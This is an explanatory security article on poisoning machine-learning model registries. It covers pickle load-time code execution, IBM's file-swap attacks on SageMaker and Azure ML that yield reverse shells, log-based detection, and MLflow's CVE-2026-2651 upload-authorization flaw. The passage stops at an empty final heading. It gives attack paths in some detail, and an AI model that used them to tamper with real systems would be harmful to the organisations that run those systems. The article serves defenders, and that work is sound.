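# Model registry poisoning: how tampering with stored machine learning models leads to code execution in production

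## How a registered model reaches production, and why loading one can run code

A trained machine learning model is stored as a set of files, which hold the numbers that training produced and usually a description of how to turn an input into a prediction. Organizations with more than a handful of models track them in a model registry, a catalog that lists each model, its numbered versions, and which version the organization has approved for use. Training jobs, test systems and production servers fetch models from the registry by name, much as programmers fetch software packages from a package index. Amazon SageMaker, Microsoft's Azure ML and Google's Vertex AI each include a registry, and MLflow is a popular open-source alternative.

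Registry poisoning means changing a registered model, its files or its labels so that users of the registry load an attacker's version. This can lead to wrong predictions or, worse, code execution. Several common model file formats can call functions while a program is loading them, so anyone who can change a registered model may be able to run code wherever the organization deploys it. This is load-time code execution, in which loading a model runs code that came with it, before the model makes any prediction.

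### From training job to serving container

Suppose a bank has six versions of a model, "credit-score", that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. The bank and the model are invented, but the registry process follows the documentation of real registries. On Monday night a training job reads the latest repayment records, fits a new classifier with scikit-learn, a Python library for conventional machine learning, and saves the result.

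The job saves the model as a directory. In the standard layout that MLflow documents, the directory for a scikit-learn model contains the model itself in model.pkl, a short configuration file named MLmodel, and several lists of the software packages the model needs. The job *serializes* the model by writing the objects in memory out as bytes. In deserialization, another program rebuilds those objects from the file.

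The job uploads the directory to the artifact store, the file or object storage that holds model files. In this example, the store is an Amazon S3 bucket. The job also logs the settings, the dataset references and the accuracy figures. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that training is not deterministic, so nobody can regenerate this record by running the job again. If the bank doubts its version 7, it can't check it by retraining the model and comparing the bytes.

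Next the job registers the model, and the registry creates version 7. The new entry stores some metadata and the address of the model's files, rather than the files themselves. *Model Version*, a reference page from Databricks, which sells a managed form of MLflow, lists this address as the "source" field.

Version 7 then waits for approval. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages* (2024) lists the statuses as pending, approved and rejected. Approval typically combines automatic tests and human review, according to the survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025). AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that marking a version as approved starts its deployment in projects built from SageMaker's templates. The same page also says that a team can write code to set the status from a test result, with no person involved.

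The bank's servers load the model by the alias "production" rather than by version number. An alias, which MLflow describes as a "mutable, named reference", is a label that points to one version and can be moved to another. MLflow recommends this arrangement because a team can then change which model serves live traffic by moving the label. On Tuesday morning an engineer moves "production" from version 6 to version 7.

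Finally, a serving container starts, which is the isolated process environment where the model is loaded and answers requests. The container looks up the alias, finds version 7, follows the pointer to the bucket, downloads the directory and loads model.pkl into memory. It runs under an execution role, a cloud identity with its own permissions. The credit-score container's role might allow it to read the applicant database.

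*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines this last step in KServe, a widely deployed platform for serving models on Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers across many machines. A helper program downloads the model from storage and exits before the model server starts. Operators can require a valid signature on the container image before Kubernetes schedules the container, but the model isn't in the image. The helper downloads it after those checks, and the download is, in Kliukovkin's words, "verified against nothing". KServe also doesn't cache models from ordinary object storage on the serving machine, so it downloads the files again for each new copy of the server. If loan applications surge on Thursday and the platform adds another copy, that copy loads whatever is in the bucket at that time, even if nobody has deployed a new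 model.

### Two records, often with two sets of permissions

The reviewer approved an entry in a catalog, but the container loads files from a bucket. Nothing ensures that these are the files that were approved unless someone recorded their fingerprint at approval and something checks it at loading.

The two records often sit in different systems with different access rules. According to MLflow's *Artifact Stores*, model files go in the artifact store and metadata goes in a separate database, and each needs its own credentials. A data engineer with broad rights over S3 may be able to replace every model in the registry without having any rights in the registry itself.

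Routing all file access through the MLflow server doesn't fully solve this. The server then uses one set of storage credentials for everyone, and MLflow's documentation warns that anyone with access to the server can reach the files those credentials unlock. Only the server's own checks can then separate one user's files from another's.

### Four ways to poison the model

An attacker who can write to the bucket can replace version 7's model.pkl without changing the registry. The catalog still shows version 7 as approved by the same reviewer, and the next container to start loads the attacker's file. In *Becoming the trainer*, a report from IBM's X-Force Red security testing team, Hawkins writes that doing this in SageMaker requires at least read and write access to S3 and read-only access to SageMaker itself.

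**Registering a version 8** requires write access to the registry, and it works where automation picks up new versions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who steals a registry's credentials and publishes a model under the tag "latest", which the application fetches at its next restart. An automatic approval test that measures only accuracy is weak protection, because a malicious file can contain an accurate classifier. The test job also has to load version 8 to measure its accuracy, so the malicious code may run there first.

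**An attacker can move the "production" alias** to another version with only permission to edit a label, without changing any files or registering anything. That version could be a malicious one left unapproved in the registry, or an old one with a known fault. Changing a version's approval status can have the same effect. In SageMaker's template projects, approving a rejected version deploys it, and rejecting an approved version deploys the latest version that is still approved.

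An attacker can also leave model.pkl exactly as the training job wrote it and alter the files stored with it. One of these, the MLmodel file, which Microsoft calls the "single source of truth" for how to load and use a model, names a loader module, the Python code that loads the model. According to MLflow's reference for its generic Python format, MLflow first adds any code folder packaged with the model to the places where Python looks for modules, then imports whatever module the file names. Importing a Python module runs its code, so anyone who can write to the MLmodel file and the code folder can control what runs when the model is loaded.

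Tampering with the dependency list can also lead to code execution, but more slowly. If a serving system builds its environment from that list, a changed line can bring in a package the attacker chose. According to Databricks' *Log model dependencies*, public packages on the list are handled automatically for online serving. MLflow's basic loading function, however, installs nothing and assumes the packages are already there, so whether this attack works depends on how the organization builds its containers.

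### Evidence that a file is the right one

Four kinds of evidence come up throughout the literature on protecting models, and each fails in its own way.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one byte of model.pkl produces a different digest. Comparing the file's digest with an expected value reveals tampering only if the attacker can't overwrite the expected value. A digest stored in the same bucket as the model protects against little more than accidental changes, because an attacker who can write to the bucket can replace both.

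An *HMAC* is an integrity tag computed from a file and a secret key. Without the key, an attacker can't make a valid tag for an altered file. But checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so any machine that can verify a model can also make a valid tag for an altered version.

A *digital signature* is made with a private key and checked with a matching public key, so being able to verify signatures doesn't let someone forge them. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The signer computes a digest of the file and signs the digest. The recipient recomputes the digest from the downloaded file and checks the signature against it. A valid signature shows who signed the file, but not whether it is the file the bank meant to deploy. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker who controls storage can substitute an older version that has a valid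 signature.

A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of who or what produced a model, from which inputs and by which process. The training log contains much of the same information, but it is unsigned, so anyone with write access can edit it. An accurate attestation can still accompany a malicious model if an attacker had taken over the training job.

These protect only the files they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that teams commonly sign the weights but not the templates and metadata files, which an attacker can still edit to change a model's behavior at run time. A signed manifest that lists a digest for every file in the directory covers those files too.

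### How a pickle file runs code

The .pkl in model.pkl stands for pickle, Python's general-purpose serialization format. A pickle file is closer to a program than to the spreadsheet of numbers most people picture when they think of a saved model.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a list of instructions for a small stack machine inside Python. The instructions add values to the top of a pile, called a stack, or take them off. Many are harmless and just create a number, a string or a list. Others import a function or class by name and put it on the stack, or call a function or class that is already there. When the instructions run out, Python returns the top value as the finished object.

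There is a legitimate reason for this. Some objects can't be rebuilt by copying data back into place, so Python lets the author of a class nominate a function that will do the rebuilding. The example in *PICKLEBALL* is an object whose weights live in a separate file. Saving it writes two things into the pickle: the name of a function that reads weights, and the name of the file to read. Loading it then takes three steps:

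1. The machine imports the named function and places it on the stack.
2. It places the file name on the stack as an argument.
3. It calls the function with that argument and keeps the result as the rebuilt object.

The format does not limit which function the first step can name. An attacker's file can name one that runs operating system commands and supply a command as its argument, and an unrestricted loader will call it the same way it calls any other function.

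The file doesn't need to contain any of the attacker's own code. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that the format stores functions by name only, so a malicious file can name functions already installed on the victim's machine. (Cloudpickle, an extended version that MLflow has used for custom models, can also store the body of a function.) The same documentation warns against loading pickle files that may have come from an untrusted source or may have been altered. The warning about altered files matters more for a registry, because an attacker could replace a model that the bank built and trusts.

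This is hard to catch from inside the loading program because the attacker's function runs during loading, before the program has an object to inspect. The object may also work normally. Hawkins notes that an attacker can add a command to an existing model instead of replacing it, in which case credit-score could go on producing the same scores as before.

Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face, the largest public model-sharing hub, in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Repositories that offered only pickle were downloaded over 400 million times a month. The share in private registries could be quite different, but I would not assume it is lower, because pickle is the traditional way to save a scikit-learn model.

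### Which formats run code, and which hold only data

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) classifies the formats that five major frameworks recommend. The table combines those results with the description of SafeTensors in *PICKLEBALL*.

| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run supplied code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, cloudpickle (scikit-learn) | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
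| PyTorch, full load | Pickle | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights-only load | Pickle, read by a restricted loader | The loader rejects types outside an approved set |
| Keras, older HDF5 files | Structure and weights, sometimes with Python code | Yes, by design; since version 3.11.3 safe mode covers these files too |
| Keras, .keras files | A JSON description and weights | Yes with safe mode off; safe mode, the default, is meant to block it |
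| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of operations and weights | Yes, by design |
| skops (scikit-learn) | A JSON description | Only types on a trusted list should load |
| ONNX | A graph limited to predefined operators | Unlikely |
| XGBoost JSON | The parameters of a fixed kind of model | No |
| SafeTensors | Weights only | No |

People are most likely to dispute the entry for SavedModel. The format contains no Python, and Kellas and colleagues group it with ONNX as a format whose operations an attacker could abuse in specific settings, with no real-world attacks on record. Digregorio and colleagues classify it as allowing arbitrary code by design, and TensorFlow's own developers describe it as insecure for untrusted models. These views are compatible because Kellas and colleagues are describing what attackers have done, while the others are describing what the format permits. When someone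 may have tampered with a registry, it is safer to judge the format by what it permits.

JSON text does nothing by itself, but a loader can use names in the text to look up and call Python functions, and a "data only" format then differs little from pickle. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws of roughly this sort in Keras and skops, all of which allowed arbitrary code to run. In one of them, Keras accepted a description that named an ordinary Python function in place of a model layer, and called that function during loading. In response, Keras 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules.

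Weights-only formats avoid most of this. A SafeTensors file contains no description of the model's structure that could call anything, so the structure has to come from program code stored elsewhere. If that code is loaded from the same directory in the same bucket, an attacker can edit it instead. This is why MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* lists many model types beyond pickle that run code on loading.

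*From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of six open-source machine learning platforms by the security company JFrog, separates inherent vulnerabilities from implementation vulnerabilities. An inherent vulnerability comes from the format or process itself. Pickle calls functions by design, so there is no bug to patch and usually no CVE, the public identifier for a known software flaw. An implementation vulnerability is an ordinary mistake, such as a missing login check, and should get both a CVE and a patch. JFrog considered inherent vulnerabilities scarier because a team that keeps all its software up to date is still exposed to them and gets no warning.

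They were already hard to tell apart in 2024. Ray, a platform for distributed computing, let anyone who could reach it over the network submit jobs. It received a CVE for this, which its maintainers disputed, saying their documentation restricts Ray to tightly controlled networks. Attackers later exploited it on thousands of servers. The Keras flaws are similarly hard to classify, because running code from a model file was inherent to the older format and became a bug once Keras offered a mode that was supposed to prevent it.

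### What the attacker starts with, and what the attacker gains

Much of the research on malicious models assumes an outside attacker. In the threat model of Digregorio and colleagues, for example, the attacker has no access to the victim's systems and has to deliver a malicious file through a public hub or by email. In registry poisoning, the attacker already has some write access to the bucket, the registry or its labels. The victim loads what looks like its own approved model, so advice to avoid models from unknown sources doesn't help.

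Hawkins lists file shares, internal wikis, workstations, public code repositories and phishing as common sources of the credentials that can give an attacker this initial access. JFrog described a scenario that combines the outsider's attack with the insider's. A data scientist loads a malicious model from a public hub, and the attacker uses the registry credentials stored on that machine to add malicious code to every registered model. Colleagues' machines and servers are then infected when they fetch the latest versions as usual. JFrog did not report an actual case of this.

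The attacker's code runs under the production execution role. Someone who could previously only write files to a bucket can now do whatever the credit-score container can do, which in the bank's case includes reading the applicant database. These extra permissions make the attack worthwhile, so the attacker gains much less if the container's role can't reach anything valuable and its isolation holds.

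Running code at load time is a different attack from poisoning the training data. An attacker who adds false repayment records to Monday's dataset can make the model favor certain applicants, but the training job still writes an ordinary file, and the harm comes from the model's scores. Editing the weights directly might plant a backdoor that activates only for a particular kind of application, but the result is still a wrong prediction. Load-time code runs when the container starts, whether or not anyone applies, and it can leave every score unchanged.

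These attacks require different defenses. Converting credit-score to a format that holds only data removes the code from the model file, but doesn't protect against false training records or altered weights. A signature made at the end of training would expose later changes to the weights or code, provided something checks it before loading, but it wouldn't reveal that the model was trained on bad data. Accuracy tests might catch bad training data, but they are very unlikely to detect a command that ran before the first prediction.

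## IBM's replacement of registered model files in Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML

The simplest way to poison a registry is to overwrite a model's file in storage and wait for someone to deploy it. Hawkins presented this attack on Amazon SageMaker and Azure ML at TROOPERS, a security conference, on June 26, 2025. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, had shown in January how an attacker could steal models from Azure ML with a data scientist's login. In the June attack, the attacker also replaces the stored model with an altered copy.

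Hawkins writes that the X-Force Red team has performed these attacks in "Adversary Simulation engagements", in which clients pay the team to attack their systems, so the attacks have apparently worked outside a laboratory. But IBM doesn't report how many clients were involved, how often the attacks succeeded or how often the clients' security staff noticed them. Hawkins describes no case of criminals using these attacks.

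### From a leaked AWS key to a shell in SageMaker

The SageMaker attack starts with AWS credentials left in a company's public GitLab account. The attacker uses them to list the models in SageMaker, picks one, and looks up where its files are stored. According to AWS's *DescribeModel* reference page, this lookup returns the model's S3 address, the record's creation time, the container image and the execution role. An attacker can use the role to choose a target.

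SageMaker keeps the model's files in one compressed archive. The attacker downloads and unpacks it, then looks for files in formats that can run code when loaded. Hawkins found several pickle files and replaced one, model.pkl, with a pickle that opens a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker type commands. Attackers like reverse shells because firewalls tend to restrict incoming connections more than outgoing ones.

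The attacker repacks the files and uploads the archive to the original's address. At the next deployment, SageMaker downloads and unpacks the archive for the serving container, and loading model.pkl runs the attacker's command. This gives the attacker an interactive shell on the endpoint, the deployed service that answers prediction requests.

### Why the attacker needs no right to edit the registry

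The minimum permissions Hawkins lists let an attacker read from SageMaker to find the model, read from S3 to download it, and write to S3 to replace it. Deploying the model takes further permissions, but the company's own staff or automation do that.

The attack needs less access than this list gives. The list uses AWS's ready-made policies, and the S3 policy gives full access to every bucket in the account, but read and write access to the one bucket that holds the model should be enough. Read access to SageMaker mainly helps an attacker find the right file, which they might also find by browsing the bucket. If a company removes a stolen key's SageMaker permissions but not its S3 permissions, the attack is still possible.

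The cloud security company Aqua reported that SageMaker's quick setup once created a default execution role that could read and write files in every S3 bucket in the account. Aqua's *Shadow Roles* says that AWS later limited the default role to the buckets created during setup, and emailed affected customers to tell them to restrict their existing roles. The change may protect models less than other files, since a team may well keep its models in a bucket that the role still covers.

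After the swap, the registry entry still shows the approved model's accuracy figures and S3 address. The only signs of the change are in S3, where the file has a new modification time and a new ETag, an identifier that changes with the file's contents. AWS's *ModelPackageContainerDefinition* describes an optional field in a registry version for the model file's ETag. An attacker with read-only access to SageMaker can't edit that field, so the recorded value would no longer match the file. This makes it more useful than a digest kept beside the model in the bucket. But somebody has to compare the two values, and the reference page doesn't mention this check at deployment.

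The same page shows that a team can include a digest in a container image's address, which ties the registry version to one exact image. But the model's address is an ordinary S3 path, and SageMaker fetches whatever is there.

SageMaker has two kinds of record that could be called a registered model. AWS's *Model Registry Models, Model Versions, and Model Groups* explains that the registry itself holds numbered "model packages". A team first creates a separate, deployable "model" from a package in order to serve it. Hawkins calls the target the SageMaker model registry, but according to AWS's *ListModels*, the listing request in the detection rule covers only deployable models. The demonstration therefore probably used the deployable record. The distinction matters for detection, but it makes little difference to the attack if both records point to the same file in S3.

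### From a phished login to an Azure ML endpoint

The Azure attack starts with device code phishing rather than a leaked key. Microsoft lets people sign in on devices that can't easily show a login page, such as a meeting-room screen, by typing a short code into a browser on another device. The attacker starts such a sign-in and persuades a data scientist to enter the code. Microsoft then issues the access token, a temporary credential, to the attacker. Checking for a fake web address wouldn't have helped, because the victim enters the code on Microsoft's real login page.

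With the token, the attacker can send requests to Azure ML as the data scientist. Teams keep their models, data and jobs in workspaces. The attacker lists the workspaces in each Azure subscription, then the models in each workspace, and downloads a model. In this demonstration, Hawkins again found a model.pkl and replaced it with one that opens a reverse shell.

The altered files go to the model's datastore, Azure ML's named connection to the storage behind a workspace. Slides from security researcher Nitesh Surana's 2023 Black Hat talk show that a workspace's storage account holds its models alongside datasets, Python scripts and logs. When someone deploys the model, the attacker gets a shell on the endpoint.

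Hawkins writes that from there an attacker can intercept the data customers send for prediction, tamper with the deployed model, or use credentials found in environment variables to reach other Azure resources. On the bank's endpoint, the attacker could read loan applications as they arrived.

The Azure demonstration is weaker evidence of a gap between storage and registry permissions, because Hawkins gives no minimum permissions for it and a data scientist's account may well have rights over both the models and the storage. Orca Security separately found better evidence. It showed that an attacker with access only to the storage account could run code in Azure ML pipelines by changing the scripts that start each pipeline step. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reports that the altered scripts ran with the permissions of the Azure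 ML compute instance, which under default settings could lead to control of the whole subscription. Write access to storage can therefore lead to code execution on Azure too, although Orca didn't test this with a registered model.

### What the demonstrations prove

Both attacks depend on a model format that runs code when loaded, but pickle is not the only risk. Aqua built a malicious Hugging Face model around a script called inference.py, which SageMaker ran automatically while loading the model. The script ran even when the user had turned off remote code in Hugging Face's library, because that setting doesn't control SageMaker's serving software. An attacker who can rewrite the whole archive might be able to use a similar script where there is no pickle to replace, though whether it would run depends on the serving container.

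In Aqua's experiment, the script used SageMaker's broad default role to plant a backdoor in storage belonging to AWS Glue, a data-processing service. A poisoned model running under the same role could presumably overwrite other teams' models too.

The attacker also has to wait for a deployment or for a new server to start. In *How does sagemaker creates a model*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, an AWS expert confirms that a customer can replace the file in S3 and keep using the same SageMaker model record, but says there was no way to make running servers fetch the new file. If the platform adds servers to handle more traffic, some may run the old model while others run the new one.

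AWS's *Best practices for deploying models on SageMaker AI Hosting Services* warns that changing model files after deployment produces "unpredictable results". The warning is about ordinary maintenance, but an attacker who replaces a model file also can't predict when the malicious code will run. It might run within the hour on a busy service, or not for weeks on a quiet one. For endpoints that host many models, AWS's *Add or Remove Models* warns that the old version may still be in memory or on the server's disk after someone overwrites the file in S3.

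This uneven timing could confuse investigators. Three of the bank's credit-score servers might be running the real model while a fourth, started during Thursday's surge, is running the attacker's. If an engineer noticed problems with the fourth and replaced it, the new server would load the malicious file again.

The bank might well notice the simplest version of the attack, which replaces the whole model with a file that only opens a shell. Hawkins describes this as a simple proof of concept. Because the file can't score loan applications, the new server would probably fail its health checks or return errors, but the command would already have run. Adding the command to a working model would avoid these errors. Hawkins mentions this option but doesn't show how well it worked in practice.

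A reverse shell also needs an outgoing connection. According to AWS, a SageMaker model can run with network isolation, which blocks all network calls to and from its container. The malicious pickle would still run there, but it couldn't connect to the attacker. Hawkins doesn't say how the test endpoints were configured, and doesn't report testing the attack against SageMaker's HMAC check or against write-once storage, which would prevent the file from being overwritten.

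### Finding a replaced model in the logs

Replacing a model this way leaves traces, because the attacker has to find the file, download it and upload another. Hawkins published queries that look for this combination of actions in SageMaker and Azure ML, and simpler search terms for MLflow.

| Platform | Activity the search looks for | What connects the events |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker | Listing models, looking one up, checking a bucket's versioning setting, downloading a file, uploading a file | The same identity and IP address, within 24 hours |
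| Azure ML | Reading a model record and a datastore record, downloading a file, uploading a file | The same subscription and resource group |
| MLflow | Searching model versions, downloading model files, or the name of IBM's attack tool | Nothing; an analyst has to connect them |

The SageMaker rule for detecting theft is the same but omits the upload. Each event is common on its own, and the rule relies on the combination being less common.

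Hawkins shows that both cloud queries found the simulated attack and identified the compromised account, but gives no figures for false alarms. A busy data science team could trigger many. Someone at the bank might list the models, download credit-score to investigate a complaint, and upload an unrelated experiment later that day. As Hawkins describes the SageMaker rule, this could match because the upload doesn't have to go to the address the download came from. Automated retraining might also match every night.

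The Azure query could produce even more false positives because it links events by resource group, a collection of Azure resources that a team manages together. Several people may work in the same group, so the query could match one person's download with a colleague's upload. The results include the user account and the names of the replaced files, so an analyst could rule out many of these cases quickly.

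More fundamentally, the SageMaker rule may have no data to search. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records administrative actions by default, but AWS's *WKLD.07* explains that these don't include reading or writing individual files in S3. Customers have to turn on logging for those events, and AWS charges extra for it. Without it, the log might show that someone listed the bank's models, but not that they replaced one.

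The rule also requires one identity, working from one IP address, to carry out every step within a day, which IBM's own scenarios don't guarantee. The SageMaker theft needs only read access, and the poisoning starts from the stolen copy, so an attacker could take the model and return weeks later with a different credential that can write to S3. The rule could also miss someone who browses the model registry itself, because listing model packages is a different request from listing deployable models, or someone who already knows where the file is and doesn't need to list anything.

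The upload is the only event that every replacement in S3 must produce, so it makes sense to watch it more closely than the rest. The expert on AWS's forum recommends that teams create a new record for each new file and never reuse a model's address. If a team follows this advice, any upload over a registered model's file is suspicious, no matter who makes it or how long they waited. A rule that flags these uploads would need the same paid logging and a current list of registered addresses, but it would probably raise far fewer false alarms than IBM's. It could also alert the team before the next deployment uses the malicious file.

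MLflow needs more preparation. Hawkins recommends starting the MLflow server with extra options that make its web server, gunicorn, log requests and errors to files, then sending those files to a central system that can compare them with other activity. The suggested search terms cover only reconnaissance and theft. Except for the name of IBM's tool, they match routine requests from legitimate users and serving containers. An attacker using other software wouldn't leave that name in the logs.

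None of the MLflow searches checks for a changed model. If the artifact store is an S3 bucket that users can reach directly, an attacker can bypass the MLflow server and write to the bucket, so MLflow's logs won't show the upload. The bank would need the S3 logs as well.

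## The MLflow flaw that let one user overwrite another's model

IBM's attackers needed write access to storage. A company can take that access away from its staff by sending every upload through its MLflow server, but the server then has to check whether each user is allowed to overwrite a given file. Before version 3.10.0, released in February 2026, MLflow didn't check this for one kind of upload, so anyone with an account on such a server could replace another user's model, even without any permissions on it.

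MITRE's *Missing Authorization Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), the official public record of the flaw, appeared on May 25 under the identifier CVE-2026-2651.

### How a server relays uploads

The flaw affects MLflow servers running in "serve-artifacts" mode, in which users send model files to the server and the server writes them to the artifact store. The bank's data scientists then don't need their own AWS keys, which avoids the risk of leaking them on GitLab. But the server writes everyone's files under one identity, so S3 can't distinguish between users.

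MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* lists the permission that each request needs. For example, reading a model version takes read permission, and changing its tags takes update permission. Whoever creates a registered model automatically gets MANAGE permission over it, and other users can receive READ or EDIT. Suppose the bank's fraud team shares the server but has no permissions on credit-score. If a fraud analyst tried to upload a file to credit-score's folder in the ordinary way, MLflow would reject the upload.

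Clients usually send large models by *multipart upload* instead. This splits the file into parts, sends them separately and joins them in storage. A single upload of many gigabytes may have to start again if the connection drops near the end. *Create multi part upload*, a page in the documentation for another machine learning platform, TrueFoundry, describes a typical exchange. The client states the number of parts, and the server returns a signed address for each part and one more for finishing the upload.

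A signed address, also called a presigned URL, is a temporary link that lets whoever holds it write to one place in storage without logging in. MLflow's developers were already working with such links in harupy's *Support multipart upload for AWS Databricks* (2023), a proposed code change. A server has to check a user's permissions before issuing a signed link, because S3 accepts uploads through any valid link and cannot check who is using it.

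### The missing permission check

MLflow decides which permission check a request needs based on its address and its HTTP method, which tells the server what kind of action to take. Miggo, a security company, analyzed the patch and found gaps in how MLflow checked both the address and the method.

One function compares the request's address with a list of addresses that lead to stored files. The list included ordinary uploads but not multipart uploads, so MLflow didn't treat a multipart upload as an attempt to write a file. A separate function selects the check for each HTTP method, but it had none for POST, which multipart uploads use. Adding the missing addresses to the list would have had no effect without a check for POST, and the patch adds both.

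*CVE-2026-2651*, an AI-generated summary from the security company SentinelOne, states that a request still had to come from a valid account. This fits MITRE's record, which lists low privileges as a requirement. The flaw therefore only matters on servers that have user accounts, because anyone who can reach a server without them can already upload files.

The bug arose because MLflow let a request through unless its lists required a check, so any feature that adds an address can open a hole if its developer forgets to update the lists. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* includes a similar mistake from 2024, when MLflow didn't properly check DELETE requests and users who could only edit an experiment could delete any stored file. Snyk's *mlflow@2.22.5*, a vulnerability list from a company that sells security scanning, includes more, among them a download address for saved models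 with no permission check. If MLflow had refused unlisted addresses by default, multipart uploads would have failed when they were left off the lists, and the developers would have noticed within a day.

### From an ordinary account to code in production

Suppose an attacker phishes the fraud analyst's MLflow password and must first find where credit-score's files are. Another flaw that MLflow fixed in 3.10.0 may have made this easy by letting any logged-in user search for model versions they had no right to see. According to Snyk, the results included model names and file addresses. No source describes anyone using the two flaws together, but a server old enough to have one also has the other.

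The attacker then starts a multipart upload to version 7's folder and replaces model.pkl with a malicious file. As in IBM's attack, the registry entry doesn't change. The next serving container to start loads the file and runs the attacker's code, as HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) described for scikit-learn models. The attacker now has access to the loan applicant database through an account meant for fraud experiments, without using any AWS credentials.

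An attacker could also exploit model files other than the pickle. GitLab lists a flaw in MLflow 3.8.0 that could let text in a model's dependency file run as a command when someone deployed the model. Another flaw, present through version 3.10.1, allowed a malicious MLmodel file to run a script in the browser of anyone who viewed it in MLflow's web interface. An attacker could use that script to act as the viewer, who might be the person who approves models.

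This route also makes the bank's S3 logs less useful, because they would record the upload under the identity of the MLflow server, which writes model files there all day, instead of the analyst's. The MLflow server's request logs are a better place to look. SentinelOne recommends searching them for multipart uploads by accounts that don't own the files they are writing to.

### What the 9.0 severity score assumes

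MITRE's record lists the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.0 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which uses a formula with eight inputs.

| Input | Value | Meaning for this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The attacker only has to reach the MLflow server over a network |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attack doesn't depend on luck or unusual conditions |
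| Privileges required | Low | An ordinary account is enough |
| User interaction | Required | Someone other than the attacker has to load the model |
| Scope | Changed | The flaw is in the MLflow server, but the harm spreads to the machine that loads the model |
| Confidentiality | High | Code on that machine can read its data |
| Integrity | High | The code can alter data and predictions |
| Availability | High | The code can stop the service |

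The user interaction value is debatable. It fits a data scientist who opens a colleague's model in a notebook, but a new serving container can start and load the malicious file automatically. With no user interaction required, the CVSS score would be 9.9.

Scope affects the score even more. If the harm stayed within the MLflow server, the same formula would give 8.0, which is high rather than critical. The critical rating therefore depends on harm to another machine that later loads a model in a format that can run code.

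Snyk's *Missing Authorization Affecting mlflow package* (2026) rates the flaw medium rather than critical. The same page gives a 0.05% chance that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, as estimated by EPSS, a statistical prediction system. The day after publication, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in MITRE's record that a proof of concept existed and that a successful attack could give total control, but that attackers couldn't easily automate it. These assessments are compatible because CVSS measures an attack's severity and EPSS estimates its likelihood.

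### Which versions have the flaw

The advisory gives inconsistent version numbers. It says the flaw affects versions up to and including 3.10.1.dev0 and is fixed in 3.10.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026) repeats this text. Python's version-ordering rules place 3.10.1.dev0, a development build, after 3.10.0, so the advisory, read literally, lists 3.10.0 as both affected and fixed.

MLflow's release notes show that version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw. MLflow's *CHANGELOG* (2026) lists the fix, code change 20919, under 3.10.0, dated February 20. The notes for 3.10.1 mention no fix for multipart uploads. A separate machine-readable field in MITRE's record also lists all versions before 3.10.0 as affected.

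The development version number probably came from the code the researcher tested. MLflow published a release candidate for 3.10.0 on February 11, and projects often give their main code the next version number around that stage. Huntr, the bug bounty platform that handled the report, reserved the CVE number on February 18. The developers would have had two days to include the fix in 3.10.0, while their main code already carried the later number.

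The confusion also appears in at least one vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) lists 3.10.1 as the last affected version, so a scanner that relies on it could flag a server that already has the fix.

The three months between the fix and the advisory are a bigger concern. The changelog lists the fix only by number, among many small changes, and the project's announcement, Lok's *MLflow 3.10.0* (2026), covers workspaces, cost tracking and a new navigation bar but doesn't mention the fix. An attacker who studied the code changes could have worked out the flaw in February, while a team that read only the announcement had no particular reason to upgrade until the advisory came out in May.

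Upgrading doesn't restore files that an attacker has already replaced, so a team that ran an older version also needs to check its stored models. For teams that can't upgrade, SentinelOne suggests turning off serve-artifacts mode and relying on the storage system's own access rules, or blocking requests to the multipart addresses before they reach MLflow.

From version 3.15.0, MLflow can now send large files directly to cloud storage through presigned URLs, and the server relays them only if those URLs aren't available. This reduces the server's load, but the permission check matters just as much because the server still controls who gets a URL.

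### A model changed after download

Even a perfect check on uploads protects a model only while it is in the artifact store. Another MLflow flaw let an attacker change a model after a machine downloaded it but before the machine loaded it.

MLflow puts downloaded models in temporary directories. According to GitLab's advisory, one function created directories that any user could write to on shared network storage, and another created download directories open to every member of a user group. The risk is greatest where several machines share a folder through NFS, the Network File System. A user on one machine could then add malicious code to a model that another machine had just downloaded, and the code would run when the second machine loaded the model.

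This attack needs more access than the upload flaw. According to Snyk, it works only if shared NFS folders use their default configuration and the attacker has a local account with access to them. Snyk traces the problem to an incomplete fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-10279, in which MLflow built Python environments in a directory that any user could write to. The earlier flaw let an attacker replace the code in the environment instead of the model.

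The advisories list 3.11.0 or a release candidate for it as the fixed version. MLflow's changelog goes from the first 3.11.0 candidate to 3.11.1, so 3.11.1, released on April 7, is the first stable version with the fix.

The flaw shows why the timing of a check matters. Suppose the bank's container downloads credit-score, computes its digest and finds that it matches the approved one. A second later, before the container loads the file, an attacker replaces it in the shared folder. The container then loads a file it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

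Checking the model at approval would miss both this attack and a replacement through the upload flaw. Checking the file against a safely stored digest right after download would catch the replacement but miss a later edit in the shared folder. To catch that edit too, the loading program has to check the exact bytes it is about to use, for instance by reading the file into memory once, then checking and loading that copy. The bank could also prevent other users from making the edit by putting downloads in a directory that only the container's own account can write to.

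### Model versions that point to other people's files

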